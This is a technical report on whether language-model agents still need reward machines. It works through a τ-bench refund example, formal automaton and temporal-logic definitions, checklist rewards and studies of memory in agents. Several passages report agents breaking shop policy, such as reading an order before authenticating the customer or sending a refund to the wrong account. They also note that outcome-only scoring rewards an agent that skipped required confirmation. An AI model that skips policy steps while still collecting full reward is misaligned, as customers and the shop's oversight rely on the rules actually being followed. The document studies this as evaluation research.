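# Do language-model agents still need reward machines? Memory in context, episode-level rewards and explicit automata

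## Background: history-dependent goals, reward machines and language-model agents

A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks which relevant events have happened in a task and gives reward accordingly. Reward machines were introduced in 2018 in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by acting and collecting reward. They were first used with simple agents that moved around grids and saw only their current situation. Many agents today are language models that call software tools and can read the record of their earlier steps when they choose the next one. Developers often train them on a single score for the whole run. It is disputed how much of the reward machine's original function these agents still need.

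### A refund that must happen in the right order

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language-model agents that serve the customers of an online shop or an airline. Under the shop's written policy, the agent must first find the customer's account by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already given a user ID. The agent may return an order only if the order's status is "delivered", and should check that first. It must list the details of the return and get an explicit yes from the customer. The refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

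Boil this down and the agent has four things to do: authenticate the customer, read the order, obtain confirmation, pay the refund. (Strictly, the last tool call marks the order "return requested" and names the account that will receive the money. "Paying the refund" is shorthand for that call.)

The last call's arguments are an order number, a list of items and a payment method. An agent that did everything properly sends exactly the same call as one that believed a stranger without checking his identity. The database also looks the same afterwards. The shop's tools catch some mistakes (the exchange tool, for instance, returns an error if the order has not arrived yet), but no argument records whether the customer agreed.

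This matters for how τ-bench keeps score. A second language model plays the customer from a hidden script, and the agent gets at most 30 actions, each a message or a tool call. The retail part has 115 tasks, and each script pins down the customer's wishes so tightly that the policy permits only one final database. When the conversation ends, a program computes

r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, the second if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In one task a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two pieces of furniture, and will settle for whichever saves her more. The agent scores 1 if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the figures 54.04 and 41.64 both turn up in its messages.

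Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a τ-bench score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since the agent might have issued a return without asking for confirmation. They accept this limitation because the score is fast to compute and needs no human judge. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking how well evaluators judge agents, still describes τ-bench's scoring as outcome-centric.

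A shop needs an agent to behave well every time, so the benchmark also reports pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed. GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. These figures are for 2024 models and are a poor guide to current ones.

### Policies, episodes and rewards that look back

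An episode is one run of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to termination. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, and the environment moves to a new state s′. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

A reward is Markovian if it can be computed from a single step, as r(s, a, s′). It is history-dependent, or non-Markovian, if it also depends on earlier steps, which makes it a function of the whole sequence of states and actions. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that tasks with non-Markovian rewards are the norm in practice.

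The refund is one of them. Let the state be the shop's database plus the latest message or tool result. Two episodes can reach the same state, in which the database is unchanged and the customer has just written "yes, go ahead", even though the agent authenticated the customer and read the order in the first episode and did neither in the second. The same refund call should earn 1 in the first episode and 0 in the second, but no function r(s, a, s′) can assign both rewards, because its inputs are identical.

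An episode-level reward is one score for a whole episode. This is independent of history-dependence, which concerns what a score depends on, though people sometimes confuse the two. The database half of τ-bench's score is episode-level and ignores the order of events. A score for the refund as the policy describes it could also be given once, at the end, but computing it would require checking the steps in the episode.

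### What a reward machine is

The standard definition comes from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, whose journal version appeared in 2022. Start with a finite set P of event names, such as "customer authenticated". At each step some subset of these events occurs, and 2ᴾ is the set of all such subsets. A simple reward machine is then a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states and u₀, a member of U, is the initial state.
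- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U, at which the machine stops.
- δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F is the transition function. It takes the current state and the events of the latest step and gives the next state.
- δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ is the reward function. It gives the number paid out on that transition.

The full version outputs a reward function at each state, while the simple version outputs a number. A reward function lets the reward vary with details of the environment, but the simple version is enough for the rest of this report.

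The labelling function L : S × A × S → 2ᴾ connects the machine to the world. It takes a step (s, a, s′) and returns the events that occurred in it. The machine receives only these labels, not the database or the conversation, so if L gets a label wrong, the machine goes wrong too.

We can restore the Markov property by treating the pair ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state as the state. The pair moves from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with the environment's transition probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability zero otherwise. The reward for the step is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). It depends only on the current pair and the current step, so it is Markovian over S × U even if it was not over S. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy earns the same expected return in the paired problem as in the original, so ordinary learning algorithms apply unchanged. *Reinforcement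 Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as maintaining just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into an ordinary one.

"Just enough" has a limit, since a machine with finitely many states can tell apart only certain kinds of history.

### The refund machine

Five event labels are enough for the refund:

- *auth*: a lookup by email, or by name and postcode, has found the customer's account.
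- *read*: the agent has called up the order's details.
- *yes*: the agent has listed the details of the return and the customer has agreed.
- *pay*: the refund call has gone through, to the original payment method or a gift card.
- *mispay*: the refund call has gone through to any other account.

The policy allows one tool call at a time and no message alongside it, so at most one label occurs per step. The machine has four progress states and two terminal ones:

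| Current state | *auth* | *read* | *yes* | *pay* | *mispay* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: nothing done | u₁ | violated | u₀ | violated | violated |
| u₁: authenticated | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ | violated | violated |
| u₂: order read | u₂ | u₂ | u₃ | violated | violated |
| u₃: confirmed | u₃ | u₃ | u₃ | **completed, reward 1** | violated |

A step with no label leaves the state as it is. Every transition pays 0 except the one from u₃ to "completed".

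Alechina and Logan, in their teaching slides *Lecture 2*, call this pattern a task completion reward machine, in which all the reward comes on entering a terminal state. Their version gives a reward of minus infinity for a violation. The refund machine gives 0, so the agent is no worse off breaking a rule than giving up halfway. A designer who wants to penalize violations more can change that one number. *RM-VLM* (2026), which concerns reward machines for tasks described in words and images, includes the same two endings in its definition as an accepting and a rejecting state.

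In this simplified example of a valid episode, Mei Davis wants only to return a water bottle. She gives her name and postcode, and the agent finds her account (*auth*, u₀ to u₁). It looks up her order, which has arrived (*read*, u₁ to u₂). It tells her that it will return the bottle and refund 54.04 to her credit card, and she agrees (*yes*, u₂ to u₃). It then issues the call for the return (*pay*, u₃ to "completed"). The rewards for these four transitions are 0, 0, 0 and 1.

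The invalid episode begins with a mistake that an agent actually made. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a τ-bench task in which a customer asks to return a camera and mentions the order number. The agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without authenticating the customer, although a second model was supposed to prevent such disclosures. In the refund machine, this is *read* in state u₀. The machine moves to "violated", gives a reward of 0 and stops.

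Suppose the agent carries on anyway, then authenticates the customer, gets a yes and issues a correct refund. The final database then matches what τ-bench expects. If the messages also contain the right figures, τ-bench gives this episode a reward of 1 and the refund machine gives it 0.

The example does not check that the items refunded are the ones the customer agreed to, and it cannot reward an agent that rightly refuses a return. A real machine for this shop would need more labels and states.

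### From gridworlds to transcripts

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines. Its running example is an agent in a small grid of offices that must fetch coffee and bring it to a desk without stepping on the decorations. The later paper added, among other things, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah.

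The 2018 paper presents the reward machine mainly as a way to show the agent the structure of its task. It argues that since somebody has to program the reward function, there is no reason to hide the program from the agent. An agent that can see the stages of its task can learn each of them separately and reuse what it learns. The paper's algorithm does this by taking each step of experience and calculating the reward it would have earned in every state of the machine. Memory comes up near the end, in a remark that reward machines "also act as a small amount of memory" and would help where the agent cannot observe everything.

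Still, even the baselines in these experiments had memory in the form of the machine's state, because without it their rewards would not have been Markovian. Memory alone was sometimes not enough. In one HalfCheetah task, which required running back and forth between two points, a standard learner that had the machine state but made no other use of the machine did no better than chance after 30 million training steps. A learner that exploited the machine's structure averaged about nine laps an episode.

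These agents started with no knowledge of their tasks. The basic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimated value for every combination of state and action. According to the 2018 paper, these values are often random at first. They don't encode what coffee is or that the agent must pick it up before delivering it.

A language-model agent differs in two ways that matter here. First, it can see earlier steps of the task. Kamath and colleagues describe how this works. When the model makes a tool call, the surrounding software adds the call to the model's input, runs the tool, and adds the result. By the time the agent considers the refund, its input holds the lookup, the order details and the customer's yes, provided everything still fits and nobody has cut or summarised it. The model's context is the part of the transcript it can read when it acts. A policy that uses past observations in this way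 is a memory-based policy, π(a | h), where h is the history so far.

Memory-based policies are older than language-model agents. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained five kinds of small neural network with built-in memory, and one without, on tasks such as finding an invisible path and remembering it after each false step. No network received an automaton's state. With a bonus for exploring, the best network with memory reached the goal in 63% of test episodes, while the one without memory never got above 6%. Without the bonus, the same best network reached the goal in only 17%. A network can therefore learn what to remember, but in these experiments whether it did depended heavily on the reward used in training.

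The second difference is what the agent knows beforehand. Yao and colleagues tested this incidentally by deleting the policy document from the agent's instructions. In the shop, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which they attribute to common sense, since the shop's rules are roughly what anyone would expect. For the airline, whose rules on baggage and fare classes are more intricate, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The shop result probably overstates how well the model followed the missing rules, because τ-bench's score would not detect that the agent had skipped a confirmation. Even so, no gridworld agent could have used common sense to make up for missing rules.

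### The argument that reward machines are obsolete

Together, these differences make a serious case that a language-model agent has no use for a reward machine. The strongest version of that case follows.

A reward machine's state is a function of the labels so far. If the labels come from what the agent has said, done and seen, the machine's state is a function of the transcript, so an agent that reads its transcript already has all the information the machine's state could provide. With the transcript as the state, the reward is Markovian without an automaton. An agent that uses the full history can also follow any policy that uses only the latest observation and the machine's state, but the reverse is false. The best history-reading policy is therefore at least as good as the best machine-assisted one, and it may be better because the transcript retains things the machine's designer did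 not label.

Language-model agents also learn differently from the gridworld agents, which needed a reward for each step in a form their algorithms could use. Methods such as GRPO, which compares the scores of several attempts at the same task, need only a score for each finished attempt. Any program that can read a transcript can supply that score, however complicated its dependence on history. A pretrained model will also carry out a plausible refund on some of its first attempts, so there is less need to guide it through the task stage by stage.

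The last argument against reward machines is that they take work to build and maintain. Someone has to choose the states, write the labelling function and revise both whenever the shop changes its policy. Models also keep getting better at following plain instructions, which does nothing to improve a hand-built automaton. On this view, reward machines were a temporary aid for agents that could not remember past events or read instructions.

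Each step has a weak point. The first step concerns what the transcript contains, not how the model uses it. Kamath and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account when the original payment had come from a credit card, even though the rule on refunds was in its instructions. The first step also assumes that the labels depend only on what the agent has seen, but some labels might depend on a database field that the agent never looked up.

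The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) observed that computer-use agents, which made dozens of clicks before their result was judged, made limited gains from a signal that showed only whether they had succeeded, even with GRPO. This observation dates from August 2025 and concerns one family of agents. Checking programs also have to be written and revised, so the argument about effort applies to both approaches.

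### Five jobs for one automaton

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the reward machine as if it had a single purpose. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) points out that the machine produces both a reward and a state at every step. The reward steers the agent towards the goal, while the state gives the agent information it cannot observe. For a language-model agent, it helps to divide these uses further, into five jobs that someone might want an automaton to do. The argument that reward machines are obsolete relies on a different substitute for each job.

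| Job | What the refund machine could supply | The proposed substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Define the goal | An exact rule for which episodes count as valid refunds | A checking program or a written rubric |
| Remember progress | The current state, shown to the agent at each step | The transcript in the model's context |
| Assign credit | A signal whenever the agent moves to a new stage | One score per episode, compared across attempts |
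| Enforce rules | A test of each tool call before it runs | Instructions and training that the agent follows |
| Support an audit | The sequence of states, with the step that broke a rule | The transcript, read by a person or another model |

In practice, a reward machine can do one of these jobs without doing the others. A shop could run the refund machine over stored transcripts every night as an audit, even if the agent was never trained with the machine or shown its state. It could also show the agent the current state as a reminder but train on a different score. The refund machine as built above does not help with credit assignment, because it gives its only reward at the end. To help, it would have to give rewards for intermediate steps, such as moving from u₀ to u₁, and the designer would have to make sure that these added rewards do not change which behaviour is best.

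The argument from information bears directly on the second job, and the argument from episode-level scores on the third. For the other three jobs, the case depends on its substitutes being good enough. Alechina and Logan argue that declarative specifications make an agent's behaviour easier to specify and explain, and guarantee that its policy conforms to the specification. These benefits mostly concern those three jobs. For one common temporal logic, they state the guarantee for an optimal policy on a task that can be satisfied, but there is no proof that a trained language model is optimal.

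The jobs also differ in timing. To block a bad refund, the labelling function has to classify the call before it runs, using only what is known then, but for scoring or auditing the episode it can use the complete transcript.

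## Writing the goal down: checking program, rubric, temporal formula or automaton

A shop that wants refunds done properly has to decide which episodes count as valid. It can write the criteria down as a script that reads the finished log, a list of questions for a second model to answer, a formula in temporal logic, or an automaton such as the refund machine. The original reason to prefer the automaton was that it makes a reward for valid episodes Markovian, but that reason no longer applies when the agent's state is its transcript.

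### Any reward is Markovian over the whole transcript

Let hₜ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, …, aₜ₋₁, sₜ) be the transcript up to step t, and let R be any reward that depends on hₜ.

1. Take hₜ as the state, so that the next state hₜ₊₁ is hₜ with aₜ and sₜ₊₁ added at the end.
2. Define r(hₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = R(hₜ₊₁), which depends on a single step and is therefore Markovian.

Nothing here restricts R. The construction is the same as pairing the environment's state with the machine's state, except that it keeps everything instead of a summary.

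Using the full history instead of the machine greatly increases the number of states. The refund machine reads one of five labels or no label at each step, so 30 steps allow 6³⁰ different label sequences, about 2 × 10²³. The machine sorts all of them into four progress states and two endings. Q-learning badly needs that compression, whereas a language model can treat two transcripts alike because their text is similar. For a language-model agent, the machine may still be a useful summary, but it doesn't add any goals that couldn't already be expressed.

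### What a finite machine cannot tell apart

An ordinary reward machine can express less than a script. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that it can reward histories differently only if a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from symbols by sequence, choice and repetition) separates them. A script that reads the log does not have this limit.

The number of states a rule needs depends on which histories can share a state. Two histories can share one only if every possible continuation should earn the same reward after both.

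For the rule "at most three refunds per episode", the machine needs one state for each count from 0 to 3, plus one for a violation. The counts can't share states because each leaves the agent a different number of refunds it may still make. In general, a limit of k refunds takes k + 2 states.

Suppose a customer wants n subtasks done in any order. The machine's state has to record which ones are finished, and there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example with n = 2, where an agent must collect coffee and mail before going to the office. Their machine has four states before the end: neither, coffee only, mail only and both. Ten subtasks can need up to 1,024 states, and twenty can need over a million. If the order is fixed, n + 1 states are enough, including the final one.

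These state counts are less of a problem than they sound, because twenty yes/no flags can represent a million states. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) builds one automaton per objective and encodes the states in binary, so an automaton with |Q| states takes about log₂|Q| variables. A script that keeps a list of finished subtasks would do much the same. The full count matters for a learner that stores a value for each state, and for anyone drawing the automaton.

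Some rules cannot be tracked with any finite number of states. Suppose the warehouse logs a batch of returned parcels and closes it, and the agent must then issue exactly one refund per parcel. Each batch size needs its own state because it requires a different number of refunds, and batch size has no upper limit.

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) study this pattern in *Counting Reward Automata* as AᴺBCᴺ, meaning N copies of A, one B, then N copies of C. They give the machine a counter that goes up with each A and down with each C, so it needs only two states besides the final one. With two counters, a machine of this kind can simulate any computer program.

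*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the reward machine a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. A stack suits tasks in which the agent must undo its steps in reverse order, such as walking into a maze and leaving by the same path. It again increases the number of states. A path of up to 20 moves in four directions allows over a trillion different stacks, and a policy that reads the whole stack may have to distinguish them all. In the maze, though, the agent needs to see only the top item.

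The limit on counting matters less in practice because real episodes end. Bester and colleagues cap episode length, which also caps the counter. If the batch task had τ-bench's limit of 30 actions, with one event per action, no successful batch could hold more than 14 parcels, and 29 counting states would cover every case. But somebody would have to redraw the machine whenever the action limit changed, whereas a script can compare two totals in one line.

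### From a temporal formula to an automaton

Few people would want to write a large automaton by hand, so they often write a formula and let software build the automaton. The usual language for tasks that end is LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: ◇p means p holds now or at some later step, □p means p holds at every step from now on, and p U q ("p until q") means q eventually holds and p holds at every step before then.

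With the labels from the refund machine, and at most one label per step, the refund goal becomes

(¬read U auth) ∧ (¬mispay U pay) ∧ (¬pay U (read ∧ (¬pay U (yes ∧ ◇pay)))).

The first clause forbids reading an order before authentication. The second forbids refunding the wrong account before the correct one. The third requires the agent to read the order and then get a yes before it pays. An episode satisfies the formula exactly when the refund machine reaches "completed".

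De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, compile such formulas in two stages. They first build an automaton whose states list the conditions that the rest of the episode must satisfy. If the list contains the clause ¬read U auth, an *auth* removes it, a *read* makes it impossible to satisfy, and any other label leaves it in place for the next step. Longer clauses make the automaton nondeterministic, because the same label can lead to more than one next state. When the order is read, for example, the automaton can count this reading toward the third clause or leave the clause for a later reading.

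A reward machine must be in one definite state at a time, so the next stage makes the automaton deterministic. It creates one new state for each set of old states that the automaton might be in. According to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023), the size of the nondeterministic automaton can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, and that of the deterministic one doubly exponentially. Ignoring constants, the bound for a formula with five operators is 2³², or about four billion states.

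The bound describes the worst formulas, not typical ones. The refund formula has 13 operators, yet its smallest deterministic automaton has six states, the same six as the refund machine. Cao and colleagues tested their method on specifications adapted from an annual competition for synthesis tools and solved a large fraction within the time limit. Their task was harder than compilation alone because it also required finding a strategy that satisfied the specifications.

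De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that formulas referring only to the past avoid one of the two exponential blow-ups in the translation to an automaton. In this form, the core of the refund rule could require that, at the moment of payment, a yes has already been given, the order was read before the yes, and authentication took place before the reading. The designer has to write the rule in the past tense from the start, because translating an existing formula itself takes a lot of computation. Shop policies often have this form anyway ("before doing X, the agent must have done Y").

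LTLf can express slightly less than automata can. Suppose a tool toggles a hold on a customer's account, and the agent must leave the hold as it found it. An automaton can check this with two states, one for an even number of toggles and one for an odd number, but no LTLf formula over the toggle events alone can express it. LDLf, a richer logic that allows regular expressions inside its operators, can express everything automata can, with the same worst-case complexity as LTLf. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) uses LDLf to write rewards. Its construction is modular, so a designer who adds a rule compiles only the new formula and combines its automaton with the existing one.

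### An automaton can also give one score at the end

An automaton can also supply an episode-level reward. For example, the refund machine can process a finished log and return 1 if the machine ends in "completed" and 0 otherwise. A script that applied the same rule would give GRPO the same rewards, so training would proceed identically.

A reward machine could show its intermediate states, such as "authenticated, order not yet read", to the agent during the run or to the training algorithm afterwards. A script that returns one number hides them, although a programmer could easily make it print its variables. A script with flags for authentication, reading and confirmation is close to being a reward machine in a different notation.

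### Checklist rewards: between a single outcome and an automaton

Scripts, formulas and automata all need events that software can recognise. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses goals without such events, such as asking a clarifying question or keeping a helpful tone. It replaces the outcome check with a checklist for each turn, from a user message to the agent's final reply.

Every item on the list is a yes/no question with a written pass condition, a pointer to evidence in an example conversation, and a weight. An item may depend on others, and some items are strict, so the conversation stops if the agent fails them. In one example, a van costs more than the customer's $500 budget, and the question is whether the agent proposes a cheaper option instead of going on to write the caption for a post. This item depends on an earlier one and has a weight of 0.2.

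GPT-5 writes the lists from existing conversations at about $0.10 each, or roughly $800 for the 8,000 training conversations. During training, a smaller judge model reads the conversation so far after every step and marks each item as satisfied or not. An item's weight counts toward the reward when the item changes from unsatisfied to satisfied, provided the items it depends on were already satisfied. The weights in each turn add to 1, and the episode's reward R is the average over its turns, so R lies between 0 and 1.

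A checklist with dependencies resembles a reward machine whose state is the set of items satisfied so far, but its partial credit changes the goal. Suppose that authentication, reading, confirmation and payment each carried a weight of 0.25 and each depended on the one before. (This goes slightly beyond CM2's design, where dependencies link items within one turn.) An agent that pays without confirmation would get 0.5, the same as an agent that reads the order and stops. The refund machine gives both 0. Whoever writes the checklist would have to penalise the unauthorised payment separately.

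Prohibitions are also awkward, because a rule the agent has kept from the start never changes from unsatisfied to satisfied. The van example avoids this by pairing the prohibition on writing the caption with a requirement to offer an alternative.

Zhang and colleagues compared giving rewards per step, per turn and per episode. With step-level rewards, the model learned fastest at first, but training then collapsed. With episode-level rewards, it learned more slowly but kept improving. They think the likely reason is the judge's random errors, because finer rewards feed these errors into training more often and GRPO's comparison between attempts can amplify them. They therefore use detailed criteria but give one reward per episode.

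The main model has 8 billion parameters. Its scores, in per cent, compare as follows with a copy that only learned to imitate the same conversations, and with the judge itself:

| Benchmark | Imitation only | CM2 | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (successor to τ-bench) | 18.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn | 26.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| BFCL-V4, web search | 13.5 | 27.5 | 20.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

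The trained model outscored the model that judged it on every benchmark except τ²-Bench. Zhang and colleagues point out that they trained with at most 10,000 tokens of context and 30 turns, while τ²-Bench can need over 30,000 tokens and up to 200 turns. When they started from a stronger 8-billion-parameter model and trained on 5,000 examples from the benchmark's own domains, the average score rose from 32.0 to 41.4, while imitation on the same data reached 32.8.

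The gains are solid for a method that needs few resources. But the comparisons are only with imitation and existing models, so we can't tell whether training with a checklist works better than training with a correct script or automaton where one is available.

### Choosing a form for the refund goal

| Form | Precision | Vague aims | Cost | Ease of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | Exact, including amounts and totals | Only by calling a judge model | Programming and tests | Reviewers must read code |
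| Rubric or checklist | As good as the judge | Good | Cheap to write, but needs a judge for every episode | Anyone can read it, but the judge's verdicts are hard to predict |
| Temporal formula | Exact if the labels are right | Poor | Short to write, plus a labelling function | Clause by clause, with software checks |
| Automaton | Exact if the labels are right | Poor | Every transition by hand, plus a labelling function | Easy as a small diagram, with software checks |

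The labelling function is itself a program. In the refund machine, it has to compare the account that receives the money with the original payment method before the machine can read *pay* or *mispay*. A shop that chooses a formula or an automaton therefore still has to write some checking code. If its rule is as short as the refund rule, a twenty-line script may be enough to check the whole rule without either.

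The best argument for the weaker languages is that software can analyze what is written in them. Suppose the shop rewrites its policy and wants to be sure that every refund valid under the new version was valid under the old one. De Giacomo and Vardi show that an algorithm can always answer this question if both versions are LDLf formulas, though sometimes slowly. No algorithm can answer it for all programs, so a shop that wrote its policy as an arbitrary program would have to rely on tests.

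Software can also detect goals that no agent could guarantee. The refund formula is one, because the customer may never agree. Standard synthesis looks for a strategy that works whatever the environment does, so it would reject the whole formula. Cao and colleagues instead look for the most valuable set of objectives that a strategy can guarantee together. If the shop listed "never pay without a yes" and "complete the refund" as separate objectives, their method would keep the first and drop the second. It is useful to know that the agent can't guarantee a refund before punishing it for a customer's refusal.

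People who can recognise a good episode but can't write the rule can compare examples instead. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) learn an automaton by asking a teacher which of two event sequences is better. To guarantee finding the right automaton, they also need the teacher to check a proposed machine and give a counterexample if it is wrong, which is hard for someone who couldn't write the rule.

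Some goals are hard to express as automata, however much effort goes into them. "Be considerate throughout" needs only a normal state and a violation state, but all the difficulty lies in labelling each message as considerate or not. The right label depends on what the customer has already been through, so a brisk reply can be considerate after a long delay. Consideration also comes in degrees. "Don't waste the customer's time" and "explain the options clearly" have the same problem.

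If a judge model supplies the label, the reward may also vary when the judge reads the same message twice. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* points out that ordinary reward machines cannot represent noisy rewards because they output fixed numbers, and it proposes machines that output probability distributions. These machines can describe the noise, but they don't make the judge better at recognising consideration.

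The shop's goal is best split into three parts. A formula or short script should check the order of the steps, ordinary code should compare accounts and amounts, and a rubric should score tone. Multiplying the rubric's score by the 0 or 1 from the exact check would prevent an agent from earning any reward for a refund it wasn't allowed to make, however good its tone.

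## Testing whether the model can carry the relevant history in its context

During an episode, the agent has to know how far it has got, however the shop writes down its goal. The argument against reward machines is that the agent can read this from its transcript. That works only if the relevant events are still in the context and the model can find them and work out the current status from them. Working out the status is easy if a single lookup gives the answer, but hard if it depends on two hundred updates that each change the result of the one before.

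*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, distinguishes three things that people often group together as "memory": the number of steps a task needs, the number of tokens a model can attend to, and whether the system keeps information from one step or session to the next. An agent with a short context can finish a very long task if the software around it keeps summarising, and a model with a huge context may still start every session without any information from earlier ones.

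### Remembering a sign at the start of a corridor

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) asked in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* whether transformers did well in reinforcement learning because they remembered better or because they were better at working out which actions had led to a reward. To separate the two explanations, the researchers defined one length for memory and another for credit assignment.

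Write h₁:ₜ for everything the agent has observed and done up to step t, and hₜ₋ₙ₊₁:ₜ for the last n steps of it. The reward memory length of a task is the smallest n for which

E[rₜ | h₁:ₜ, aₜ] = E[rₜ | hₜ₋ₙ₊₁:ₜ, aₜ]

at every step of every history. In other words, it is how far back one must look to predict the reward as well as the full history allows. The transition memory length is the same thing for predicting the next observation. Ni and colleagues prove that some optimal policy never has to look back further than the longer of the two.

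At a given point in an episode, the credit assignment length is the smallest n for which the best action earns more over the next n steps than any worse action does. For the whole task, it is the largest such n that an optimal policy meets during the episode. If there are several optimal policies, the one with the smallest figure counts. When all the reward comes at the last step, the credit assignment length is the whole episode.

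The refund is long on both measures. Its reward depends on authenticating the customer, which may have happened near the start of the conversation, and that step doesn't affect the reward until the refund goes through.

Ni and colleagues tested memory alone with the Passive T-Maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with a possible goal on either side. The agent sees at the start which goal is correct, walks to the junction and turns. It receives a small penalty for each step on which it falls behind, so it gets immediate feedback on its walking. In an episode of T steps, the memory length is T and the credit assignment length is 1. In the Active T-Maze, the agent must first take one step left, away from the junction, to see which goal is correct. The reward for that step comes only at the final turn, so both lengths are T. An agent that forgets which goal is correct can only guess, for an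 expected return of 0.5.

The transformer solved Passive T-Mazes of every length tested, from 50 steps to 1,500. An LSTM, a recurrent network that compresses the history into a fixed-size state, began to fail at 250. In the Active T-Maze, both failed at 250. The transformer did better at around 100 steps, and extra layers helped it up to about that length but not beyond. Poor memory can't explain the transformer's failure, since the same kind of network had remembered a sign for 1,500 steps. The agents still reached the junction, but they hadn't learned that the detour was worth making.

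These were small networks that learned one task from scratch, with at most 10 million training steps. The sign carries only one bit, and Ni and colleagues point out that their measure of memory length ignores how much the agent has to remember. The good memory result did not fully carry over to images. In a version where the agent had to remember a colour, the transformer's success rate over longer delays was close to one in three, which an agent without memory could achieve.

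Later work on such agents has mostly studied what happens when the sign no longer fits in the context. Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory*, gave a standard transformer a 90-step context and a task that depended on the colour of a pillar seen early on. In the red-pillar episodes, its return fell by nearly half once the pillar had left the context. The return stayed stable for networks that passed a few memory tokens from one segment to the next. Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sliding Windows*, let the agent choose which stored observation to discard at each step. They trained it in a Passive T-Maze of length 16 and tested it at length one million, where two stored observations were enough. An observation that the agent keeps because it determines the correct final turn serves the same purpose as an automaton's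 state, without anyone having to design it.

### When an automaton beat a recurrent memory

The best evidence that an automaton can help an agent remember comes from *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021). They used three small worlds, each with three rooms joined by a hallway, and the agent could see only the room it was in. In the first, pressing a button made a cookie appear in one of the two other rooms. In the second, a sign showed the agent which symbol to reach and sometimes in which room. In the third, the agent had to open two doors to get coffee, but the two keys were in unknown places and it could carry only one at a time. The hallway made all three tasks hard because it looked the same whatever had happened before.

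The automaton was learned from the agent's experience rather than written by hand. The agent first moved at random for 200,000 steps. A search procedure then looked for a machine with at most ten states that best narrowed down which event labels could come next. An ordinary learner received the machine's state along with the current observation. Whenever a label appeared that the machine had ruled out, the search ran again, and if it found a better machine, the agent relearned its policy from scratch.

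The baselines were A3C, ACER and PPO, each with an LSTM memory, and DDQN, which saw its last ten observations. All of them also received the event labels. The agents with a learned reward machine reached the best possible policy in the cookie world and came close to it in the symbol world. In the keys world, learning a separate policy for each machine state helped considerably. The baselines did better than random moves but made little progress in any of the worlds, even though the comparison favoured them by using their best run and the median run of the agents with a reward machine.

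Walking from one room to the next took fewer than ten steps, so DDQN's ten observations held enough information in principle to keep track of the history, but DDQN never learned to use them that way. With a reward machine, the agent didn't have to learn this, because the machine already split one hallway into several situations: no cookie yet, a cookie somewhere, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

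A reward machine can reproduce the rewards correctly without storing the history an agent needs. The smallest machine that reproduces the cookie reward gives a reward of 1 when the agent eats a cookie and stores nothing about what happened before. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore searched for a machine that predicts observations rather than one that only reproduces rewards. The refund machine similarly does not record exactly what the customer agreed to.

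None of the competitors was a transformer, and none could read instructions. They had to learn from reward alone that the cookie's location was worth remembering, whereas a language model is told what matters in its instructions. The designer still had to supply the event labels, and Toro Icarte and colleagues left open how to handle noisy ones.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A language model could have every event in its context and still get the status wrong. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. The obvious way to follow an automaton through n events is to make n transitions in a row, and in a long enough episode n exceeds the number of layers. The network then needs a shortcut that reaches the final state in fewer sequential steps. Some automata allow such a shortcut, but others probably don't.

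*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts these problems into four tiers, each of which includes the ones before it. In the shop they might look like this:

| Tier | Kind of update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | A value, once set, stays | Has the agent authenticated the customer? |
| Aperiodic | A new value replaces the old one | What is the customer's current address? |
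| Soluble | The new value depends on the old one | Is the hold on or off after many toggles? |
| General finite | Variables exchange values | Which parcel is on which of five shelves after many swaps? |

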